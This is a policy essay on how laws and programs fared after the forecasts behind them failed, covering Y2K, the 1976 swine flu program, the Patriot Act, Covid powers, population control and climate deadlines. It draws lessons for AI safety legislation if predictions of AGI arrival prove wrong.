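Neither the serious disruptions nor the many lawsuits that had been forecast occurred. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) counted hundreds of reported computer problems but no serious disruptions. The General Accounting Office's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) found only 42 lawsuits that could have invoked the act, of which 18 did. Plaintiffs had filed all but one of the 42 before 2000 began. The count may be too low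 because only two states could search their records for such cases.

A trade group told IT World Canada that the act had prevented a "legal firestorm". The act may have discouraged some lawsuits, but so little broke in January 2000 that few people had anything to sue over.

Nobody had to repeal either law, because their main protections covered only statements made by July 2001 and failures before 2003. Mulvin's history mentions no attempt to end these protections early.

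### Who paid for the false alarm?

People began mocking the year 2000 warnings almost immediately. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the problem had been the "biggest global con of all time". Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* used the failed prediction to attack environmentalists, who had made quite different predictions. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004) cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63 percent of whom thought the problem had been mostly hype.

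The officials who led the Y2K effort fared surprisingly well. The Senate committee closed on the day its charter required and praised a long list of people for the success. John Koskinen, who coordinated the government's preparations, became chief administrator of the District of Columbia in September 2000, according to News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000).

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the threat before 2000, attributes this to incentives. A manager who argued for doing less would be blamed if anything broke, while one who overspent could always say the spending had worked. Almost every large institution had chosen to spend, so hardly anyone wanted an inquiry afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's only official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

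Officials had also begun to predict less disruption before the date arrived. In November 1999 the U.S. Department of Commerce expected that the remaining glitches would have limited effects and be fairly easy to fix. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) had been predicting few serious disruptions since September. The people most embarrassed in January 2000 were those who had still been predicting collapse in December.

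### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen estimated that the world had spent about $200 billion on the problem, roughly half of it in the United States. Other estimates reached $500 billion or more. It is hard to tell what this money achieved, because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Koskinen found it ironic that the success of the repairs had made people doubt that the problem had been real.

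The countries and firms that spent little on repairs offer a partial test, because they should have suffered more if repairs made the difference. Quiggin points out that Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999 and that the country repaired only its critical systems. Eastern Europe did little or nothing, and many small American businesses weren't ready. None of them had serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that organizations should have fixed most systems only after they failed.

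The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that spending differed less than it appeared to. It divided each country's spending by a measure of how many automated systems the country had. The results still ranged from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160 to one. But automated tools had also cut the price of repairs, from an estimated $1 to $2 per line of business software in 1996 to a few cents later. If the price fell from $1 to 3 cents, a country that waited could do the same work for 3% of the cost, which would explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

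Late starters also learned from others' tests. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators, which engineers tested for about a year without finding a problem. Analysts had expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. The Senate committee reports that by late 1999 they expected 0.001 percent to fail.

Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and copy the Americans too, if copying was so cheap. That is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to test equipment such as elevators before others had anything to copy.

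Some failures also went unreported, and some did serious harm. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there. According to Mulvin, a date error at a hospital in Sheffield, England, gave 154 pregnant women wrong results from prenatal tests, and at least two terminations followed.

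The comparison supports Quiggin on minor systems, where rich countries could probably have spent less without much risk. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because even Italy worked on its critical systems. Koskinen believed that without the last two years of work the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3. Nobody can check this, because no country left its major banks unrepaired.

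Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research firm IDC put the worldwide cost of year 2000 hype at $70 billion, a little over a fifth of the $320 billion that IDC thought the world had spent. The head of New Zealand's year 2000 commission rejected the $70 billion figure because it relied on comparisons with countries that depended less on technology.

It would be even harder to show that AI safety laws had prevented anything. A handful of companies build most frontier models, and the state laws cover all the big American companies, so there is no obvious comparison group like Italy, which did little to prepare for the year 2000 problem. If California's incident reports stay nearly empty, supporters will cite them as evidence that the law worked, and opponents will cite them as evidence that it was never needed.

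### The swine flu program of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, a US Army base, left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Tests found swine flu, the type of virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios. President Ford's administration decided to vaccinate nearly every American before the next winter. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress passed a law that let people injured by the vaccine claim against the federal government rather than the manufacturers.

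Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next health secretary, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. Doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million.

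People might have accepted 400 cases as tragic but tolerable in a severe epidemic, but no epidemic came, so the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh them, and the government stopped the program in December. The combination of the missed forecast and the side effect damaged the program. If the vaccine had been harmless, people might have remembered the program as an expensive precaution, much as officials remembered the year 2000 repairs.

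Supporters of the swine flu program fared worse than Koskinen did. Neustadt and Fineberg describe a "progressive loss of credibility" for public health authorities. The new administration removed David Sencer, who had recommended the program as head of the government's disease control agency. New administrations often replace senior officials, but Sencer's part in the decision made it hard for him to stay.

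The damage spread to vaccines against other strains of flu. In his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study, Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, wrote that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release influenza vaccine that the government had been withholding.

The liability law held up better than the program, even though it rested on the same forecast. It became more useful when the forecast failed, because it gave hundreds of injured people somebody to claim against. In 1986 Congress created a permanent scheme that compensated people injured by childhood vaccines and limited lawsuits against manufacturers.

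### The Patriot Act's moving end date

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans expected more attacks on that scale. Section 215 made it easier for investigators to obtain business records. Lawmakers were uneasy about such powers, so they set the section to expire at the end of 2005. The National Security Agency later used Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk.

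No attack on that scale followed, but Congress kept postponing the powers' expiration date. Reporters revealed the bulk collection in 2013. Two years later, Congress let the powers lapse for one day, then restored them with new limits until December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. In November 2019, Congress used a spending bill to extend them to March 15, 2020, according to the privacy group EPIC (2019).

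The failed forecast hardly affected these renewals, because supporters could always point to a current threat. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2020), a senator argued that terrorist organizations "still search constantly for opportunities" to attack. The senator's claim gave no date for an attack, so a year without one could not disprove it.

Section 215 lapsed on March 15, 2020, more than 14 years after its first end date. The House had voted to extend it for three more years with modest reforms, but the two chambers couldn't agree on a broader set of changes, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In a speech recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2020), Senator Mike Lee objected that intelligence agencies had spied on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The warrants at the center of that dispute came from a different part of surveillance law, but Section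 215 happened to need a vote while senators were angry about them.

Even then the powers didn't disappear completely. Investigators could go on using them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

Whether a law with a sunset clause survives depends on the politics of the month it expires. Even if AGI hadn't arrived, Congress could easily extend Section 1535, which set up the Pentagon's AI committee, by adding a few lines to the next defense act. It could also forget to extend it during a fight over something else.

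### After Covid

Covid was a real danger and killed more than a million Americans. Governors and health officials closed businesses and required masks under emergency powers, most of which came from laws that predated the disease. Accurate warnings about the disease did not protect these powers.

State legislatures quickly cut back health officials' emergency powers. By June 2021 at least eight states had passed laws limiting those officials' authority, and Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021) attributed this to anger over the response to the pandemic. A Kaiser Health News review, carried by Medical Xpress (2021) that September, found that at least 16 states had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantines or isolation, and at least 17 had banned vaccine mandates or passports or made them easier to avoid. Covid hospitalizations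 in some areas were then near their highest levels of the pandemic, so legislators had not waited for the emergency to end.

*Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023) gives the fullest count of changes to state laws on emergency health authority. Between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on the subject and enacted 191, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Of the new laws, 65 reduced emergency authority and 17 expanded it. Many of the others regulated how officials could use particular measures, such as mask mandates. By the end of the period, 21 states had limited what governors or health officials could do in a public health emergency. Some capped how long an emergency order could last, and others let the legislature end one.

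Seven in eight of the bills failed. Some of the new laws seemed sensible, since a legislature has good reason to want a say in an emergency that lasts for years. But the Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) warned that many of them would weaken both everyday public health work and the response to future pandemics.

### Costs did more damage than wrong forecasts

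| Case | Did the feared event happen? | What the response cost people | What became of the law or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 laws | Only minor failures | Limits on some people's right to sue | Ran out on schedule |
| Swine flu program | No | A rare but severe side effect | Stopped within months |
| Patriot Act, Section 215 | No attack on the same scale | Privacy, mostly without their knowledge until 2013 | Renewed repeatedly, then lapsed |
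| Covid emergency powers | Yes | Closed businesses, mandates | Cut back in many states |

How much people suffered from the response to a threat explains what happened to these laws better than whether the forecasts failed. The year 2000 laws ended quietly, even though their forecasts failed in front of the whole world. The Covid powers did badly, though they should have done best if failed forecasts caused backlash. Section 215 of the Patriot Act caused its supporters little trouble until the public learned how the government was using it.

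Four cases can't prove a rule, and famous cases are a poor sample because emergency laws that lapsed without incident are mostly forgotten. Party politics also mattered, especially after Covid. But the pattern fits Patashnik's theory that laws provoke backlash when they clearly burden organized groups.

For AI, this suggests that supporters of SB 53 should worry less about January 2028 than about a costlier measure, such as Sanders's moratorium on data centers, because voters may not distinguish between the two. The swine flu vaccine's side effects disrupted vaccination against other kinds of flu, and anger about masks led to health officials losing powers they needed for other diseases. If Congress passed an expensive AI law because of a forecast and AGI then failed to arrive, frustrated legislators might cut back the cheaper laws too.

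### Why the year 2000 is an imperfect guide to AI

Engineers knew when the year 2000 problem would occur and how to fix it, by finding and correcting the two-digit dates in programs. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how to make it reliably safe. Within hours on January 1, 2000, it was largely clear whether computer systems would fail, but the effects of AGI are unlikely to become clear that quickly.

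After the date passed, the year 2000 laws also had almost nothing left to apply to, while AI safety laws would still apply to models trained in 2028.

Quiggin's best argument against the year 2000 scare is that 1999 passed without a serious failure, even at poorly prepared organizations. Gartner had expected about 35 percent of year 2000 failures to occur that year, so Quiggin argues that people should have expected very little in 2000. Someone who applied the same reasoning to AI would take the danger more seriously after 2026, when models from several companies broke into other organizations' systems.

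The politics are less favorable for AI safety laws than they were for the year 2000 laws. Phillimore and Davison note in *A precautionary tale* (2002) that corporations and governments that routinely opposed environmental precautions championed precautions against the year 2000 problem. The year 2000 laws protected companies from lawsuits, so business had no reason to attack them when the forecasts failed. AI safety laws impose duties on companies, which could immediately use a missed AGI date as an argument against the laws. There was also no powerful group of skeptics in 2000 ready to say they had been right, whereas Trump and his advisers have already called the AI warnings a hoax.

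Congress could also avoid arguing about the year 2000 laws, because they were going to expire anyway. SB 53 has no end date, so opponents have to challenge it openly to get rid of it.

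## What happened to population policy when the mass famines forecast in the 1960s did not come?

Most population policies outlasted the famine forecasts. In 1977 Indians voted out a government that had pressed millions of poor men into vasectomies, but India kept its family planning program and directed it mainly at women. China limited many couples to one child until 2015, and the American family planning law of 1970 is still in force. When these policies did change, the failed forecasts were seldom the main reason.

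### The famines of the 1970s

William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that populations in poor countries were exploding while farming stagnated, so several of these countries would reach a food crisis by 1975. They said American wheat couldn't feed them all, and they listed India among the countries that should receive no help.

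A year later Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*. Its prologue predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026).

Elsewhere in the book, Ehrlich called his more detailed scenarios possibilities, not predictions. Decades later he complained in Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* that people kept quoting them as predictions. But in 1970 he had told CBS News that "the end" would come sometime in the next 15 years. Ehrlich often dropped his own hedges, whereas it was mostly other people who dropped the ones in *AI 2027*.

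Famine struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia, and West and East Africa in the 1970s. The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian, counted four to five million deaths from starvation that decade, most of them due to war. Ehrlich had forecast "hundreds of millions". If that means at least 200 million, his forecast was at least 40 times Devereux's count. When Ehrlich's book came out, about one person in four was hungry. Half a century later it was about one in ten, although the world's population had more than doubled.

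Better farming was the main reason the famines did not come. High-yield wheat seeds first reached India in 1963, before either book was published, and the government encouraged seed imports during the food crisis of 1965 to 1967. Within five years the wheat harvest had grown by 150 percent.

Supporters of population control couldn't claim credit for preventing the famines, as officials could for preventing Y2K computer failures. Ehrlich had written that nothing could prevent the famines, and a birth avoided in 1976 would have saved very little food before 1980.

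### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper (Dorling 2026, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*), and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

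Simon was right about the decade, but he was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a long commodity boom, a recession soon followed, and an international agreement propping up tin prices collapsed in 1985. Economists who later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices are also poor evidence about hunger. But a bet with a date and a check is easy to remember, and people still cite it as the moment Ehrlich was proved wrong.

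### India's sterilization drive

India's government adopted family planning in 1952, in its first five-year plan, to speed up economic development. Fear of famine later made the program harsher. According to *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, the monsoon failed in consecutive years in the mid-1960s, and the United States tied its food aid to population control. India set numerical targets and began paying people to accept contraception or sterilization.

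By the early 1970s the new seeds had eased the food shortage, but officials kept the targets and payments. The most coercive campaign came in 1976, when harvest gains were greatest.

By then officials had a reason other than famine to limit population growth. *Getting family planning and population back on track* reproduces a statement by India's health minister, Karan Singh, who wrote that population growth was itself slowing the economy, so the country couldn't wait for education and development to lower the birth rate. He announced that states could make sterilization compulsory.

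Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, which let her jail opponents and censor the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, made sterilization a personal cause. According to *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021), India carried out about 8.3 million sterilizations between April 1976 and March 1977, more than three times as many as the year before. About three-quarters were vasectomies.

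State governments first put pressure on their own staff. Bihar's most senior civil servant announced that health workers who reached less than half their sterilization target would lose their jobs, and Uttar Pradesh withheld a month's pay from more than 24,000 health workers who had missed theirs. These workers and other officials then put pressure on the public. In some places people needed a sterilization certificate to get subsidized food, irrigation or medical care, and one Delhi teacher threatened to fail students whose parents didn't provide one. A government inquiry later recorded 1,778 complaints of deaths related to the operations.

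Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March 1977. Her Congress party lost badly, and she lost her own seat. Party leaders had apologized for the sterilization campaign while asking for votes. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* found that the party's losses came mostly in the regions where officials had pushed sterilization hardest. Malkin reported for TIME, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that sterilization had contributed more to Gandhi's defeat than any other issue.

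Sur's data support this. Congress did worse in 1977 in states with larger increases in sterilization, but its 1971 results show no such pattern. However, those states were mostly close to Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi had the most influence. He was also bulldozing the city's slums, as The New York Sun's *Birth Control* recalls, so some of the anger near the capital may have had other causes.

The historian Matthew Connelly, who wrote *Fatal Misconception*, a history of the global population control movement, interprets the election as voters rejecting population control itself. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* disputes this, and the later record supports the objection. The new government ended the forced campaign and renamed the Ministry of Health and Family Planning the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare. Sterilizations fell from more than eight million a year to less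 than one million. But the system of targets and incentives stayed, and women's share of the patients rose from about a quarter during the campaign to more than 80 percent. Gandhi returned to power in 1980 and received the United Nations Population Award in 1983.

One measure from 1976 lasted even longer. The government froze each state's share of seats in parliament according to the 1971 census, so that states wouldn't gain power by having more people. The freeze was due to end in 2001, but parliament extended it for about another quarter of a century. By then hardly anyone was defending it out of fear of famine, but without it the southern states, where birth rates had fallen fastest, would have lost seats to the north.

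The coercion also seems to have damaged trust in government doctors for decades. Sur estimates that the average increase in sterilizations lowered the share of households using public health care in 2015–16 by 18.6 percentage points, in a country where about 44 percent use it. The estimate compares a few dozen states by their distance from Delhi, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, households in the hardest-hit states reported less confidence in government hospitals and more in private ones, where many practitioners have no medical qualifications.

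### China's one-child policy

The forecast behind China's one-child policy came from a missile scientist, Song Jian. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh describes how Song adapted work associated with the Club of Rome, which had sponsored computer models predicting that economic and population growth would exhaust the planet's resources. Song and a colleague calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, the population would pass 3 billion by 2050. Between 1978 and 1980, Song persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only solution. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh argued that Americans were wrong to see the policy as simply the product of a repressive communist regime, because its core ideas came from Western science.

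The weak point in Song's calculation was the assumption that women would keep having three children. Fertility had already fallen during the 1970s from nearly six births per woman to fewer than three. Whyte, Wang and Cai calculate in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that as much as three-quarters of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

That earlier decline wasn't entirely voluntary. In the 1970s the government enforced late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and a limit of two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles to detect unauthorized pregnancies early. They threatened to deny babies from these pregnancies household registration, which families needed for ration coupons and schooling.

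By about 1990 Chinese fertility was below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population steady in the long run. The one-child policy lasted another 25 years.

China's one-child policy lasted partly because its supporters could take the forecast's failure as proof that the policy was working. The population came nowhere near the predicted 3 billion, and officials credited the policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai reject that figure and attribute most of the decline in fertility after 1980 to economic development. But a government that believed the figure had good reason to continue the policy.

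The policy also had an enormous staff. Local officials' careers depended on meeting birth targets, and fines for extra children brought in money for local governments. In March 2013 the government merged the national birth planning commission and the health ministry into a new agency, and that November it announced a further exception to the one-child rule, for couples in which only one spouse was an only child. This order suggests that the commission had been protecting the policy, though the leaders may have already decided to relax the rule and dealt with the commission first.

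In late 2015 the Chinese government announced that every couple could have two children. By then it was mainly worried about an aging population with too few workers. It raised the limit to three in 2021 and has since begun paying parents of young children.

### American family planning, at home and abroad

President Nixon told Congress in July 1969 that population growth would be "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny" for the rest of the century. In December 1970 he signed the Family Planning Services and Population Research Act. It created Title X, which funds clinics that provide contraception, mainly to people on low incomes.

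Many supporters worried about population, but they also argued that poor women were having more children than they wanted because they couldn't afford contraception. Congress based the law mostly on that second argument, and its stated purpose is to make voluntary services available to anyone who wants them.

In 1972 American fertility fell below replacement level, which left little reason to fear a population explosion at home. Title X, the federal family planning program, kept growing anyway. Its defenders said it prevented unplanned pregnancies, screened for cancer and tested for sexually transmitted infections, services that would be just as useful in a country with a shrinking population. Congress let the program's spending authorization lapse in 1985 and never renewed it, but kept funding the clinics every year.

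Title X's opponents have mostly fought it over abortion, although the law has barred its grants from paying for abortions since 1970. In 2019, without any change to the law by Congress, the first Trump administration prohibited Title X clinics from referring patients for abortions, and many clinics left the program. The number of patients fell temporarily, from nearly 4 million in 2018 to about 1.5 million in 2020, partly because of Covid. The Biden administration reversed the rule in 2021.

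The clearest case of a government giving up the forecast came in August 1984, when the Reagan administration declared population growth "a neutral phenomenon" at a United Nations population conference in Mexico City. It argued that free markets would do more for poor countries than population control. This was close to Simon's view.

The administration continued American aid for family planning abroad but attached a new condition, known as the Mexico City policy, which denied the money to foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion. Since 1993 Democratic presidents have dropped this condition and Republican ones have restored it, always within about a week of taking office from the other party. The policy had been reversed this way six times by January 2025, and none of the reversals followed news about harvests or birth rates.

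### Was it the forecast or the coercion?

The failed famine forecasts do not seem to have brought down population policies. It was clear by the late 1970s that the famines hadn't happened on schedule, yet China adopted its strictest limit in 1980, five years after the famine date in the title of the Paddocks' book. India retreated in 1977, but probably because of coercion, since food had been getting more plentiful for years and voters turned on the government within months of the worst abuses. American policy has followed party politics and religious opposition to abortion. This fits the research on repeal, which finds that party turnover and the burdens a law puts on organized groups matter more than whether its supporters were right.

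The failed forecast probably had some effect in the United States. Nixon's Republicans had treated family planning as a way to avoid a crisis. Once the party no longer believed in the crisis, its leaders had less reason to resist members who objected to abortion, though the forecast's failure did not create those objections.

Ehrlich has received most of the ridicule. In November 2026, 58 years after *The Population Bomb* and eight months after he died, the journal PNAS published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked the tribute for leaving out his support for coercive sterilization. The ridicule did little harm to his career, since Stanford gave him a named professorship in 1977 and he stayed there until the end of his career.

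Ehrlich's critics may also exaggerate his influence. Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged India's sterilization programs and China's one-child policy. Ehrlich did want the United States to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns. But India had set its targets before he published the book, and Greenhalgh traces the Chinese policy to a different group of Western scientists.

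Title X is the encouraging precedent for AI safety laws. Its text included a second reason from the beginning, so its supporters didn't have to invent one after the first failed. SB 53 is similar because California's legislature cited both inconsistent company reporting and the possibility of catastrophe as reasons for the law. People would be less likely to believe campaigners who relied entirely on AGI arriving by 2027 and turned to other reasons only in 2028.

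China's experience shows the opposite danger, that a harmful law can become very hard to repeal. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal agency was ready to review the technology. People could take each year without a catastrophe as evidence that the pause was working, and the agency's staff would have little reason to conclude that the country had never needed it.

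## Have missed climate deadlines brought down climate laws?

Missed climate deadlines don't seem to have brought down any major climate law. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, and Britain's Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, but in both cases the argument was mostly about energy bills and the economy. Failed predictions have played a larger part in the debate in the United States, where President Trump has used them to dismiss climate change altogether, but Congress had already cut the main climate subsidies, largely for other reasons.

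### Forecasts, action dates and legal targets

People use "climate deadline" to mean three things. An event forecast gives a date by which something will happen, such as the Arctic losing its summer ice. An action date is the latest date to do something that keeps a goal within reach, such as halving emissions by 2030 to limit warming. A legal target is a duty in a statute, such as Britain's duty to reach net zero by 2050, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

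Only an event forecast can turn out to be false. If an action date passes and nobody has acted, the goal becomes harder or impossible to reach, but that doesn't prove anyone wrong. If a government misses a legal target, it has failed in its duty.

The AI debate has all three kinds of date. "AGI by 2027" is an event forecast. The New York sponsor's warning that the window for policy may close soon is an action date without a specific year. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in January 2028, is a legal deadline that companies will have to meet whether or not AGI has arrived.

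### How "12 years" became the end of the world

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, which contains two findings that mention 2030. The report forecast that warming would likely reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It also found that in model pathways that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

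*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" slogan to the forecast, since 2030 is 12 years after 2018. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (Wagner and Samaras) traces it to the emissions cuts. Neither the forecast nor the emissions cuts imply a disaster in 2030.

The Guardian's headline on the day of publication, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*, still gave an action date. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described young people as thinking that "the world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change", according to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez* (2019). This version added the end of the world but kept the condition. When Trump compared AI warnings to climate warnings in September 2026, he left out the condition and spoke of people who had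 predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. He treated the action date as a failed event forecast, although 2030 was still four years away.

Even as a forecast of when warming would reach 1.5°C, 12 years was at the fast end of the range. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, explained the arithmetic to young protesters in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). He put warming so far at about 1°C and the current rate at a little over 0.2°C per decade, which leads to 1.5°C around 2040. Reaching it by 2030 required less likely numbers, such as 1.2°C of warming already and a rate of 0.25°C per decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. Many readers similarly took the fast scenario in *AI 2027* as the expected one.

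The 2023 doomsday date that Marc Hyden cited in his R Street Institute article on AI has the same origin. In 2018 Greta Thunberg tweeted a scientist's warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The five years were a deadline for action, and the tweet gave no date for the extinction. The claim was still wild, and Thunberg later deleted the tweet.

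Climate scientists objected to the 12-year slogan early on. In Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), Kate Marvel, then at NASA, said that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off" but a slope. Allen worried about what teenage protesters would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming would not feel like Armageddon to most of them.

The world then warmed faster than Allen's best estimate. 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and two studies took this as a sign that the long-term average was crossing 1.5°C too, Grist reported in an interview with Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer. Hulme worried that people who had treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge would now become cynical or give up. So a forecast can hurt its supporters even when the event comes early, if they have led people to expect a catastrophe with it. Safety campaigners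 could face the same problem if AGI arrived in 2027 without the catastrophe people expected.

### Seventy-nine predictions of catastrophe

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, the oldest from 1970. According to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 forecasts were wrong. About 43 percent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

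The perfect record of failure is weaker evidence against apocalyptic forecasts than it seems because, as Rode points out, people can only observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast if it fails. AGI forecasts are different, because people would still be alive when AGI arrived. The collection also left out ordinary climate forecasts, such as those of average temperature, so it isn't a test of climate science.

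Rode and Fischbeck also found that predictions made before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21 years, and concluded that it is always about 20 years away. But the predictions varied widely around those averages, and many forecasters chose dates close enough that they risked embarrassment. Only 11 of the predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by the end of 2020. Those 37 must have been for dates about 20 years ahead or less, and some of the others for dates much further ahead.

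In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts and other people in less than half of theirs, so the public mostly saw the least careful ones. Rode and Fischbeck believe that repeated failures undermine trust in the underlying science, and they advise scientists to make small, short-term predictions regularly so that people can judge their accuracy. That seems sensible, and forecasts of METR's time horizons are an AI example. But the study counted only predictions and search results, so it doesn't show whether failed forecasts reduced trust or weakened any climate law.

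### Do deadlines help while they last?

Asayama and colleagues think deadlines do harm even before they expire. A government that is running out of time may redefine success, for example by letting the temperature pass 1.5°C while promising to lower it later. Or it may turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth. This would not reduce emissions, so somebody would eventually have to remove the carbon dioxide or keep the cooling going indefinitely.

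They also fear that talk of an emergency could serve as an excuse for authoritarian government, and that countdowns alienate people who aren't already worried. More fundamentally, they argue, climate damage will probably be gradual and intermittent, so people told to expect a sudden disaster may stop believing the scientists when they don't see one.

An Australian climate blogger argued in *Don't kill climate deadlines* (Sou, 2019) that nobody can plan a change in a country's energy system without dates. A deadline can prompt a government to begin work it might otherwise never start, even if it finishes late. Sou expected opponents to attack scientists if catastrophe did not come by the predicted date, but thought this better than scientists being blamed for letting it happen.

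This is a good defense of action dates and legal targets, but not of false event forecasts. Wagner and Samaras call the 12-year deadline scientifically wrong but politically useful, because a decade is short enough to focus attention and long enough to replace many cars and power plants.

In the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, the communication researcher Patrice Kohl describes an experiment with more than 1,000 participants that tested whether the 12-year deadline slogan works. One group read a news article with the deadline, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. People who had read about the deadline saw climate change as more severe than the control group did, and more strongly supported making it a government priority. They also felt more able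 to do something about it, although critics had predicted despair.

The refutation also made people feel more able to act, but only the deadline article significantly increased political support. That doesn't prove the deadline article was better than the refutation, because readers of each were compared with people who had read nothing.

Other results are less encouraging for campaigners:

- Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021), in *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, reached the conclusion in their title after experiments with 9,911 German and American voters.
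- Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, showed about 3,000 people in Spain one of six scenarios, from 1.5°C to 4°C of warming by 2100. The worse scenarios did not significantly raise support for climate policies or willingness to pay for them. A second survey of about 4,000 people, which varied the type of disaster, found no consistent effect either.

The Spanish scenarios were about the end of the century, so they are weak evidence about a date only a few years away. Wording may also matter. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes research in which people felt a threat "within 20 years" was more urgent than the same threat "by 2046". "Within 20 years" is also harder to check later, because readers have to know when it was written. Sanders's data center bill has this problem because it quotes predictions without their dates.

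The experiments suggest that a near deadline may slightly raise support for a policy before the deadline arrives. None of them tested what people think of a policy after its deadline has passed, the question that matters most for AI laws.

### What opponents do with the misses

On September 18, 2019, just before a global climate strike, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy's list of 30 failed predictions. The Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) quotes them as saying that none of the apocalyptic predictions due by then had come true. The examples include Ehrlich's predictions of famine, a prediction that the Maldives would be under water by 2018, and Prince Charles's 2009 statement that 96 months were left to save the world.

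The list mixes different kinds of claims. Ehrlich's prediction of famines was not about global warming, and the prince gave a deadline for action, which can't be false in the way a forecast can. One of the newspaper's examples, a prediction of an ice age by 2021, still had two years left.

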